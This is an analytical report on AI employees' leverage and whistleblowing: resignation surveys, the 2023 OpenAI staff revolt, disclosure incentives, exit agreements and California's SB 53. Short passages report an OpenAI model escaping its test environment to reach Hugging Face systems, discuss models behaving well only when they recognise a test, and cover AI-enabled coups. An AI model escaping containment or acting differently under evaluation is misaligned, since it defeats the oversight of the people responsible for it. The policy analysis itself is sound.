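In a survey of 524 AI researchers in September and October 2019, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision. A quarter said they would speak out publicly, and 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on such weapons. The survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), covered researchers who had had papers accepted at one of two leading machine learning conferences.

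Among those who opposed such work, 75% would avoid doing it themselves, 42% would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% would do nothing.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues counted threats to resign together with actual resignations, and threatening to resign is much easier than doing it. The result therefore does not show that a third of a company's researchers would leave, which would put the company in serious trouble. Only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who did were more likely to work in universities. Many were probably imagining a decision that their employer would never make. Some people do resign, as several Google employees did in 2018 over Project Maven, a military AI contract. *Activism by the AI Community* also cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society,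 compared with 5% of all technology workers.

Job applications are a better test than hypothetical questions because applicants have something to lose. Abdalla and colleagues asked computer science students which companies they had applied to, what worried them about such companies, and how they reconciled their applications with those worries. Ethical concerns came last of the six factors in the survey's ranking question, with an average rank of 5.0, while pay came first at 2.3. About 65% of the students had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

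Among students who had applied to a company linked to a practice that worried them, only 55% said they were less likely to apply after the survey showed them examples. Some of the others said the salary and prestige mattered more, or that every large company did such things. Students also commonly argued that the company would hire someone else, although many participants in the Swiss experiment had refused when someone else was certain to replace them.

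The two surveys conflict less than they may seem to, because they asked about different choices and the respondents had different alternatives. Most people consider helping to build a weapon that chooses its own targets much more serious than joining a company with a poor record on privacy. In 2019, a researcher with papers at the top conferences could expect other offers, so u was high. Many of the students were looking for a first job in a weak market, and one would have taken an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. A person with the same θ may refuse in the first position and accept in the second.

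Abdalla and colleagues also found that students underestimated how much their peers cared. While 30% were concerned about military use of their work, only 17% thought that people in their field were. On invasions of privacy, 22% were strongly concerned, but only 1% thought that people in their field were. The sample is small, and people who volunteer for such a survey may care more than average. But if the pattern holds among employees, it makes resigning a considerably weaker way to put pressure on a company. A company can usually absorb one resignation, while a hundred can cause a crisis, and people who believe they are alone in their concerns have little reason to propose leaving together.

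### The ultimatum at OpenAI

The strongest threat to quit on record in AI came from OpenAI's staff in November 2023. OpenAI's board, which controlled the company on behalf of a nonprofit, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November, accusing him of not being "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit the same evening. On Sunday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, promised to hire both men and any colleagues who wanted to follow them.

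By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and added that Microsoft had assured them there were positions for everyone, as Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported.

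The threat was credible because the staff would have lost little by leaving. In the model, Microsoft had raised u almost to the level of their existing jobs, since they could expect to do similar work with the same colleagues under the same leader. Other companies were also trying to recruit them, and the chief executive of Salesforce offered to match their salaries. As more employees signed, the others could be more confident that they would not be leaving alone. Losing nearly everyone at once would have been fatal to OpenAI, because it could not have replaced them from the ordinary labour market at any premium.

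Even so, the directors did not give in immediately. On Monday they were still prepared to test whether people would really quit. Investors were also pressing them, and some were considering legal action. Altman returned after five days, with help from Microsoft and other investors (Fortune, 2023). It is therefore impossible to say whether the staff could have won alone, but their threat at least gave everyone else a reason to settle quickly. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had removed Altman, also signed the letter. He later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

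The staff used this power against the people whose job was to oversee management. Helen Toner, a director, testified that the board had acted over a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to its oversight. Another director, Tasha McCauley, said the board had doubted whether it could trust what he told it. Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. The employees wrote that the way the directors removed Altman had undermined OpenAI's mission, and they may well have believed it. Many also owned shares, which gave them a financial stake in the company's survival. One employee, Joshua Achiam, put the value of his at more than $10 million in 2026 (The American Bazaar, 2026).

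Toner and McCauley left the board when Altman returned. Campbell, testifying for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, said their replacements did not have the same kind of safety experience. During 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied how to prepare for highly capable AI, and its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping such systems under human control. The company offered the members other jobs, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, and she left. Her account does not prove that the old board would have kept the teams.

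The episode shows that employees' power to leave does not inherently serve safety. Here directors suffered for trying to hold a chief executive to account, and they would have suffered whether or not their judgement was right. A future board that considers removing a popular leader over safety will have to ask how many staff would follow that leader out.

### Leaving to found a competitor

Departures had already shaped OpenAI in another way. Around the end of 2020 a group of its senior people left, including Dario Amodei, who had led its research. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, which Ortutay and O'Brien describe as a rival "formed by a group of seven ex-OpenAI leaders". In Hirschman's terms, Amodei had given up on voice. He said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust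 and pursue your own.

Leaving to start a competitor can harm a company far more than leaving for a quiet job elsewhere. When employees left OpenAI to found Anthropic, OpenAI lost experienced people and then had to compete with them for researchers and customers. During the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI customers who wanted a fallback approached Anthropic, according to The Irish Times. OpenAI's directors also explored a merger with Anthropic. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports Sutskever's testimony that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about the idea. A merger might have put people who had left OpenAI three years earlier in charge of it.

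A rival with a reputation for caution also makes later departures easier. Before Anthropic existed, a researcher who disliked OpenAI's approach to safety but wanted to work on the most capable models had few places to go. A company that offers similar work with a stronger commitment to safety makes leaving more attractive to the people who care most about safety, so their current employer has to treat them better or pay them more to keep them.

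The drawback is that the founders added another company to the competition. They also took their objections out of OpenAI, where they had held senior positions, so OpenAI may have become less cautious. Whether the industry is safer overall depends on whether Anthropic has done more to improve its rivals' standards than to speed them up. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the founders had stayed, so people who agree about the facts can reasonably disagree about this. But leaving to start a rival company does not slow the work in the way a refusal can, because the people who leave keep building the same kind of technology.

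### Bargaining power when AI does the work

This leverage depends on companies needing their employees. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet", because they were in short supply. *Activism by the AI Community* opens with his remark and describes how much power this scarcity gave them. Newcomers could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares, replacements were hard to find, and a company could not keep operating with minimal staff.

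The paper also gave reasons why that power might fade. Universities were training more people, although demand for them might grow just as fast. Estimates of the existing talent pool ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people, so it was hard to know how scarce skilled people were. If companies moved from research towards applying known methods, they might need less skilled staff. New recruits might also lack the shared culture of a small field in which people had attended the same conferences for years.

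Automation could weaken staff more than any of these. AI companies now use their own models for much of their programming and a growing share of their research. Suppose AI allows the company that needed eight of the ten candidates to do the same work with four. The premium per person falls from $35,000 to $15,000, and the total from $280,000 to $60,000. If the company needs only one person, it can hire the candidate who has no objection and pay no premium. A company that needs fewer people can select for willingness to do the work as well as for skill, so its remaining staff may be less inclined to object. If every employer cuts staff in the same way, u falls too, because people who leave have fewer places to go.

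For a while, AI may instead give some employees more leverage. When four people directing AI systems do the work of eight, each departure removes a quarter of the company's capacity instead of an eighth. The few who understand how a new model was trained, or can tell a promising research direction from a poor one, may be harder to lose than ever. They keep this advantage only as long as AI cannot supply their knowledge or judgement, or quickly teach it to a replacement. Leverage also becomes concentrated in this small group, whom the company can afford to pay very well, while programmers whose work AI already does lose theirs.

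At a halfway stage, high salaries for top researchers could therefore make it look as if staff still had great bargaining power, even if a walkout by most of the workforce would no longer stop development. A better test would be how long the company could keep developing its models if a large part of its staff left at once.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the same reasoning to political power. Even dictators have needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, so an illegal seizure of power could fail if enough of them refused. AI systems that can do those jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary. Davidson and his co-authors worry about heads of state, but also about the leaders of AI companies, who might control such systems first.

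The proposed remedies include rules against using AI to help with a coup, and technical safeguards that make AI systems refuse such requests. Refusals trained into the software would replace some of those that used to come from people. This can work only if the leadership cannot quietly remove the safeguard. For now, the employees who train and test the models are best placed to notice such a change, so the safeguard still depends on some of them being there and being willing to object.

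## How insider reports raise the chance of detection

Employees whom a company could easily replace may still know things that it needs to keep quiet. If they tell a regulator, they raise p, the chance that an authority detects and penalises a breach. They don't need rare skills to do this, because a cleaner's photograph of a blocked fire exit is as useful to an inspector as an executive's. The pressure on the company depends on how many people know and how likely each of them is to report.

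### Why a secret known to many is hard to keep

Suppose that n insiders know about a breach and that each reports it with probability q, whatever the others do. Each stays silent with probability 1 − q, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is therefore

**1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

If 50 insiders each independently have a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is about 39%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is about 5%. When each insider's chance of reporting is small, halving the number of insiders protects a secret about as well as halving that chance, so a company can keep its secrets either by making staff afraid to report or by telling fewer of them.

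A report does not always lead to a penalty. In the first section's example, inspectors working alone had a 5% chance of catching the company, and deterrence required 20%. Suppose 50 insiders each have a 1% chance of reporting, and the regulator successfully pursues three reports in ten. Each insider then has a 0.3% chance of causing a penalty, and the 50 together have a 14% chance. Together with the inspectors' 5%, this raises p to about 18%. Reaching the required 20% would take 58 insiders.

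The formula assumes that insiders decide independently, but they may all fear the same manager or share a belief that excuses the breach, such as that they are in a race. At a company with 50 insiders, for example, there might be no chance of a report for 90% of breaches, and a 10% chance that each insider reports for the other 10%. The average q is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report falls from 39% to about 10%. People may also hold back because they expect a colleague to report. In that case q falls as n rises, and a bigger group is not much more likely to produce a report.

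The formula also counts only people who know enough to make a convincing report. If a company has 5,000 employees but only 12 understand that a test result is false, n is 12, and a q of 1% gives an 11% chance of a report. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample knew the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing. Someone who has seen only a suspicious email is less likely to report it and less likely to be believed.

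### How likely is one person to report?

Nobody can observe q directly, but two sources give a rough idea of it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar formula, with time added, to estimate how long a large conspiracy could last. To estimate the chance that one person would expose a secret in a given year, he used three secrets that insiders did expose: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and unsound forensic work at the FBI.

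His estimates range from about 4 in a million for the first two to 245 in a million for the FBI. At these rates, a secret shared by many thousands of people will probably come out within a few decades, but a small group could keep one for a long time. Even at the FBI rate, a secret shared by 50 people would have only a 7% chance of being exposed from within over six years.

The estimates are very loose. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about PRISM because he wanted a low estimate. If only 500 had known, the estimated rate would be 60 times higher. But he used only secrets that came out, and including any that never did would lower the rate.

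People seem far more willing to report ordinary violations at work. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, surveyed retail and food service workers and found that 38% had experienced violations of labour standards. Of those who had, 26.5% complained, mostly to management, and 1.4% reported the violation to a state or federal agency. If each of 50 people independently has a 1.4% chance of reporting a violation to the government, there is about an even chance that at least one of them will.

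But these workers had a personal stake, since many of the violations concerned their own pay. An employee gains less by reporting a danger that threatens strangers. Weil and colleagues attribute the low rate of complaints to fear of retaliation, and found that unionised workers complained to the government about eight times as often. So q seems to depend heavily on how safe people feel reporting.

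### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, studied who first exposed the frauds reported at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with shareholder lawsuits, which law firms file almost automatically when bad news lowers a share price, and kept those against companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed suits that courts had dismissed, suits that had settled for less than $3 million and others that seemed weak, which left 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, because companies usually settle without admitting wrongdoing.

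Dyck and colleagues read roughly 800 news articles per case to find whoever had started the exposure. They applied this test strictly, crediting the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal in the Enron case even though the press called Sherron Watkins the whistleblower.

In about 30% of cases the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152 cases, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices company disclosures, 7%.

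Dyck and colleagues suspect that the 17% share for employees is somewhat too low, since an employee may have secretly tipped off a journalist who got the credit. The study also covers only frauds that somebody caught, so it cannot show how often employees knew about a fraud and said nothing. Still, employees did better than the professionals whose job was to look for fraud. The researchers estimate that access to inside information makes a person or group 15 percentage points more likely to be the one who exposes a fraud. This advantage disappears when larger frauds count for more, perhaps because big cases make it worthwhile for outsiders to investigate.

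### Making it cheaper and easier to report

Case histories of this kind can't show what would make more people come forward, so researchers have studied the question in workplace safety, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates in the US. OSHA and its state partners carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2016, covering less than 1% of the eight million workplaces they regulate. A company with a dangerous machine is therefore much more likely to be caught because the machine's operator reports it than through a routine inspection.

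If fear of losing their jobs keeps employees quiet, they should report more when losing a job costs them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in unemployment benefits. After the increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that employees had been keeping quiet about real problems.

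Fear of retaliation probably explains the effects, because they appeared mainly in firms where retaliation was more likely, as judged by weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. Benefits may rise while other things, such as the local economy, are also changing, but a general economic change would not obviously have produced that pattern.

Dahl and Knepper found something similar in sexual harassment complaints. After North Carolina cut its unemployment insurance programme by half, the selectivity of complaints rose by more than 30%, which means that victims tended to bring only their stronger cases. The higher share of well-founded complaints probably means that some people with genuine cases stayed silent.

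Telling employees that they are safe from retaliation may do less to encourage reports than reducing what they stand to lose. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which explicit assurances had the opposite of the intended effect. Dyck and colleagues also found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, made any difference, although their data ended only two years later.

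Employees may also stay silent because they do not know whom to tell or doubt that anyone will act. In *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) studied whether publicity encourages them to report. OSHA usually issues a press release about a violation only if the penalty exceeds a threshold, typically $40,000. Two companies with similar records can therefore get very different publicity if one penalty is just above the threshold and the other just below it.

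The study covers 554 press releases issued between 2003 and 2023, all about penalties no more than $30,000 above the threshold. For each one, Heese and Leonelli counted the tips that OSHA received about the same industry in the same county in the six months before it and the six months after. They compared the change with the change in other counties in the same state where OSHA had inspected the same industry at about the same time but imposed a fine too small for a press release.

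Tips rose by about 15%. Inspections prompted by tips rose by 14%, and the resulting violations and fines rose by 21%. Tips increased more when the press release mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, and they did not increase significantly unless the news media covered the release. The increase occurred mainly in states with high union membership and in counties far from an OSHA office. The last result suggests that tips add most to detection where inspectors seldom go.

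The effect is small in absolute terms, at less than one extra tip per press release, and it disappeared after about six months. But press releases cost the regulator very little, and the 400 or so extra tips led to an estimated 172 inspections and 845 detected violations.

Injuries also fell, by about 144 in total, between the seventh and the twenty-fourth month after a press release. The tips' role in this is less clear, because earlier research that Heese and Leonelli cite found that firms improve safety when they see a competitor publicly shamed. Some of the fall might have happened if nobody had called OSHA.

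The same data help estimate the last term in the formula, the chance that the recipient acts. About 29% of the tips that federal OSHA received led to an inspection. Employees seem to sense that regulators often don't act on tips. In Leonelli's survey of almost 4,000 employees, about half thought that regulators were uninterested in acting against companies or unable to.

### What companies do after a report

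A report could also change how a company behaves later, because managers learn that their staff are willing to talk. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, found that companies that had faced whistleblowing allegations went on to misreport their finances less and avoid tax less aggressively than similar companies that had faced none. The difference lasted for at least two years after the year of the allegation.

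POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* describes a sample of 317 public companies whose employees had complained to OSHA of retaliation between 2003 and 2010. The sample therefore leaves out whistleblowers who did not suffer retaliation or did not complain about it. Before the allegations, these companies had been more likely than others to misreport. This supports the whistleblowers' credibility, but it also makes the decrease in misconduct harder to attribute to whistleblowing, since a company at its worst may improve anyway when it changes its managers or auditors. Comparing these companies with similar ones reduces this problem but does not remove it.

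Reports may raise the penalty as well as the chance of detection. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), by Wilde and three colleagues, links whistleblower involvement to larger fines and longer prison sentences for executives. An insider can supply documents that make a case easier to prove. However, people may be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would draw heavier penalties even without a whistleblower.

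### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

The studies so far count reports and penalties but include little about the people involved. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to record who each whistleblower was, what they reported and what happened to them.

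The typical whistleblower was in their mid-forties, well educated and doing well in a large organisation. At least a third were executives. Nearly all acted partly for moral reasons, but at least a third also had a grudge, and 27% had some financial incentive. Between 20% and 33% had taken part in the wrongdoing.

Whistleblowers in the sample tended to report internally before going outside, and Beri and Baker note that other research has found the same. This suggests that many turn to regulators or journalists only after their managers have failed to act. The BART engineers similarly went to a board member after their managers failed to act.

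Most of the 30 suffered retaliation. Employers dismissed 20–30% of the whole sample, and 27–37% suffered harassment. At least four people received death threats. Ordinary whistleblowers may suffer retaliation somewhat less often. In a 2017 survey that Heese and Leonelli cite, 44% of employees who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation.

In four-fifths of the cases, the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event. Where Beri and Baker could establish when it ended, it had lasted a median of three years, and eight years or more in a quarter of cases. Yet at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering it. The wrongdoing probably lasted so long because it took time for someone willing to report it to find out, and more time for that person to get anyone to listen.

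At least two-thirds of the organisations had had an earlier whistleblower, and at least half had a later one. This seems to conflict with Wilde's finding that companies improve after a report. But many of the organisations had tens of thousands of employees, so a scandal in one department may have had little effect on another. Two-fifths were government bodies, which do not respond to fines as companies do.

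The sample leaves out people who stayed silent and people whose reports failed. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by noting colleagues who knew and kept quiet, but the information was too patchy to publish. Selecting famous cases probably distorts some results more than others. For example, only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, but someone who reports anonymously and is never identified is unlikely to appear on a list of famous names.

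### Paying people to report

Governments can also pay for information. The main American example is the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. The SEC runs a similar programme that gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty.

Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government is a major customer and employees can often seek a reward under the False Claims Act, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how heavily an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. But employees exposed only 27 of the frauds in the study, and healthcare may differ from other industries in ways nobody measured.

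*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used a better test and found a smaller effect. It examined more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. During this period, three appeals court decisions improved the financial prospects of whistleblowers in some parts of the country but not others. The affected courts then received 6.9% more lawsuits than expected from the change elsewhere.

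One worry is that financial rewards could discourage people who would have reported a danger out of duty, because colleagues may assume they did it for the money. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence as conflicting. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had sued under the False Claims Act and so stood to gain financially, but who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. This evidence is not strong, because people tend to describe their own motives generously. The court decisions are more informative. Lawsuits increased overall, so even if higher rewards deterred some people, they attracted more.

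Higher rewards do not seem to have lowered the quality of lawsuits, although critics argue that rewards encourage false or trivial reports. The critics have some support, since Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only 30% of lawsuits under the False Claims Act led to a settlement. But Dey and colleagues found that after the court decisions, the Department of Justice investigated claims for 36.5% longer, and the shares of cases that it joined and that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. One of the decisions had strengthened whistleblowers' position in settlement talks, which might explain some of the extra settlements, but not the longer investigations or the rise in cases the department joined.

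Dyck and colleagues also report that frivolous lawsuits were less common in healthcare than elsewhere. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they counted lawsuits brought by shareholders rather than by employees seeking a reward.

Even if rewards do not lower the average quality of reports, a regulator needs staff to read them all. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Beri and Baker cite criticism that it had only 30 to 50 people to sort through the tips. If a regulator doubles the number of reports without hiring more staff, it may act on a smaller share of them, and the chance of detection, p, may hardly rise.

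Rewards can also compensate whistleblowers for lost income. Dey and colleagues traced up to 1,168 whistleblowers and compared them with coworkers of the same gender and similar age in similar jobs. The whistleblowers earned about $6,500 less per year in the long run, while their expected reward was about $140,000 on average, which would cover more than 20 years of lost income.

That average does not reflect the risk of suing, since most cases never settle. The researchers also had to infer each person's income from the median for their neighbourhood. Someone who loses a good job does not necessarily move, so the real losses may have been larger. In their lawsuits, more than a third of the whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs, and only about a fifth of cases involved no retaliation.

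Very large rewards might reduce the number of reports. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* (McCombs School of Business, 2026) describes a mathematical model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell an employee who could fix it. If the reward for reporting is too high, the manager keeps the defect secret because they expect the employee to go to the regulator.

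In the formula, the reward raises q, the chance that each person who knows will report, but lowers n, the number of people who know. Suppose it doubles q from 1% to 2%, and the company responds by cutting n from 50 to 20. The chance of a report then falls from 39% to 33%, and fewer people are in a position to fix the problem. Zheng and Nan have not tested the model on real companies, so nobody knows how large a reward would have to be for the chance of a report to fall. Some whistleblowers have received tens of millions of dollars under the False Claims Act, and employees still expose an unusually large share of healthcare fraud.

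### Reporting dangers in AI

This evidence applies best to AI rules that produce records. Someone who smuggles AI chips past export controls leaves invoices and shipping documents. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower programme could help enforce those controls. A company that claims to have run a safety test it skipped has falsified a record, as in accounting fraud, and an employee with access to the logs can prove it.

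It is harder to report that a system is dangerous. An OSHA inspector can visit a factory and see whether a machine has a guard, but competent researchers may disagree about whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. A researcher who suspects this may therefore doubt that there is anything to report, and the regulator may be unable to tell whether the report is right. If this uncertainty lowers q to 0.1%, and the regulator successfully pursues three reports in ten, 50 insiders add only about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of detection.

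A published limit would help here, as it does in structural engineering. If a rule requires a delay when a test score exceeds a set figure, an employee only has to show that the company skipped the test or ignored the score. But the rule's value depends on the quality of the test. A company could follow the rule exactly and still release something harmful, and its staff would then have no breach to report.

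Employees could also get help judging whether a violation has occurred. Beri and Baker propose an advice service that would tell potential whistleblowers whether they have reasonable grounds to think so. Published cases may also help. Heese and Leonelli found that tips about the kind of violation described in OSHA's press releases increased after the releases, while other tips did not increase significantly, so employees apparently learned from the examples what to look for. A new AI regulator would have few examples to publish at first.

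Few people may also know about a problem in the first place. A frontier AI company can employ thousands of people, but perhaps only a few dozen see the full results of a dangerous-capability test. That number could shrink further as companies use AI systems to run the tests and summarise the results. Companies also have legitimate reasons to restrict access, such as preventing the theft of their models, so it may be hard to tell whether a company is restricting access for security or to hide a problem.

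Rewards would need adjusting too. If a law capped the fine for an AI company at $1 million, even a 30% share would bring the whistleblower only $300,000, and some newcomers to the field were earning at least that much a year by 2020. Beri and Baker therefore suggest paying AI whistleblowers a larger percentage unless the penalties are very high. The reward has to stay below the penalty, since otherwise a company and an employee could stage a violation and split the profit. Companies usually face no penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, so a whistleblower who reported one would have no fine to share in.

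Money may not make up for the social consequences of whistleblowing either. Beri and Baker point out that AI research is a fairly close-knit field, and a whistleblower might lose friends and future colleagues as well as a job. In their sample, between 47% and 77% of whistleblowers had to overcome such social pressures.

Delay may be a bigger problem in AI than in accounting. Investors can recover some of their money several years after a fraud, but nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights. A report that arrives three years late could still lead to a penalty, and the prospect of a penalty may deter a company. To prevent the harm, an insider would have to report before the release, when they may have little to show a regulator except a disputed forecast.

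## Secrecy agreements, retaliation and legal protection in AI companies

An AI researcher who wants to warn about a model before its release may have only weeks to act and could lose several years' income. Employment contracts, payment in shares and immigration rules all make speaking out riskier. Whistleblower law reduces some of that risk, but it mainly protects people who report a breach of the law, and many of the dangers that worry AI staff don't involve one.

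### What an employee risks by speaking

Most AI staff sign a confidentiality clause, which forbids them to share internal information such as test results. Some also sign a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company even when they reveal nothing secret. An employee bound only by the confidentiality clause can still say that the company is careless, but cannot use internal information to support the claim.

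Companies rarely have to sue, because the possibility of a lawsuit is usually enough to keep employees silent. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes Christopher Wylie as one of the few technology whistleblowers to have risked liability for breaking secrecy agreements. Wylie had worked for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and his account of how it harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles led to a series of federal inquiries.

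AI companies also pay much of their staff's income in shares, which typically vest (become the employee's own) over several years. Suppose an employee has $2 million of vested shares and $1 million of unvested shares. They think that if they report a danger, the company's value will fall by 5% and they will have a 40% chance of being dismissed. If they are dismissed, they lose the unvested shares and 5% of the value of their vested shares, a total of $1.1 million. If they keep their job, they lose 5% of the value of all their shares, or $150,000. Their expected loss is $530,000, before counting any lost salary.

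If the company can also cancel the vested shares of anyone who leaves without promising never to criticise it, an employee who is dismissed and refuses to promise loses all $3 million, and the expected loss rises to $1.29 million. Even without such a clause, shares, unlike a salary, make the whistleblower lose more money the more seriously outsiders take the warning. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell without its cooperation, so the company can keep some influence over people who left years ago.

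Foreign staff have less time to recover from a dismissal. A worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled staff, generally has at most 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

The law often does not cover these risks. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Federal protections for private-sector staff apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. Recently, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

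### OpenAI's exit papers

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested units, which entitled them to part of the company's profits. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

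The news site Vox reported the terms on 17 May. The next day, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature on them. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise the company.

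If Altman was right that the company had never carried out the threat, the company had lost nothing by making it. Because the agreement was secret, staff who remained could mistake their former colleagues' silence for satisfaction. But the arrangement worked only if every departing employee signed or kept quiet. If each had an independent 2% chance of refusing and speaking out, the chance that at least one of 100 would do so was about 87%.

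In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements had required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to seek the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures.

### The Right to Warn letter

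In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them, including Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there signed anonymously. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focused on illegal activity. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

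1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. To set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

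OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and in October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them. In its October 2024 safety policy, it promised that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. It also promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, and protection from retaliation. These changes partly met the first two requests, but neither company agreed to tolerate the public release of confidential information.

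Outsiders can check such promises only if they can read them, and even a published policy doesn't show what happens to people who use it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The institute's overall safety grades, which covered much more than whistleblowing, ranged from a C+ for Anthropic to an F for two Chinese companies.

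### California's law

The main American law that specifically protects AI whistleblowers is California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

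Any employee may report a violation of SB 53 to a government agency or to someone with authority inside the company, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A violation could be a false statement about catastrophic risk, or a failure to report a serious incident or follow the company's published framework.

Far fewer employees are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. The protection covers only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute notes that a court could read this definition to include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. An employee outside that team may not know whether they are protected until they have been dismissed and sued.

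The danger also has to be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also arise in a particular way, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out does not count, however large.

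The bill does not protect contractors. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed them from it and cut the maximum penalty for breaking its safety rules from $10 million to $1 million. AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so some of the people most likely to find a problem have the least protection when they report it.

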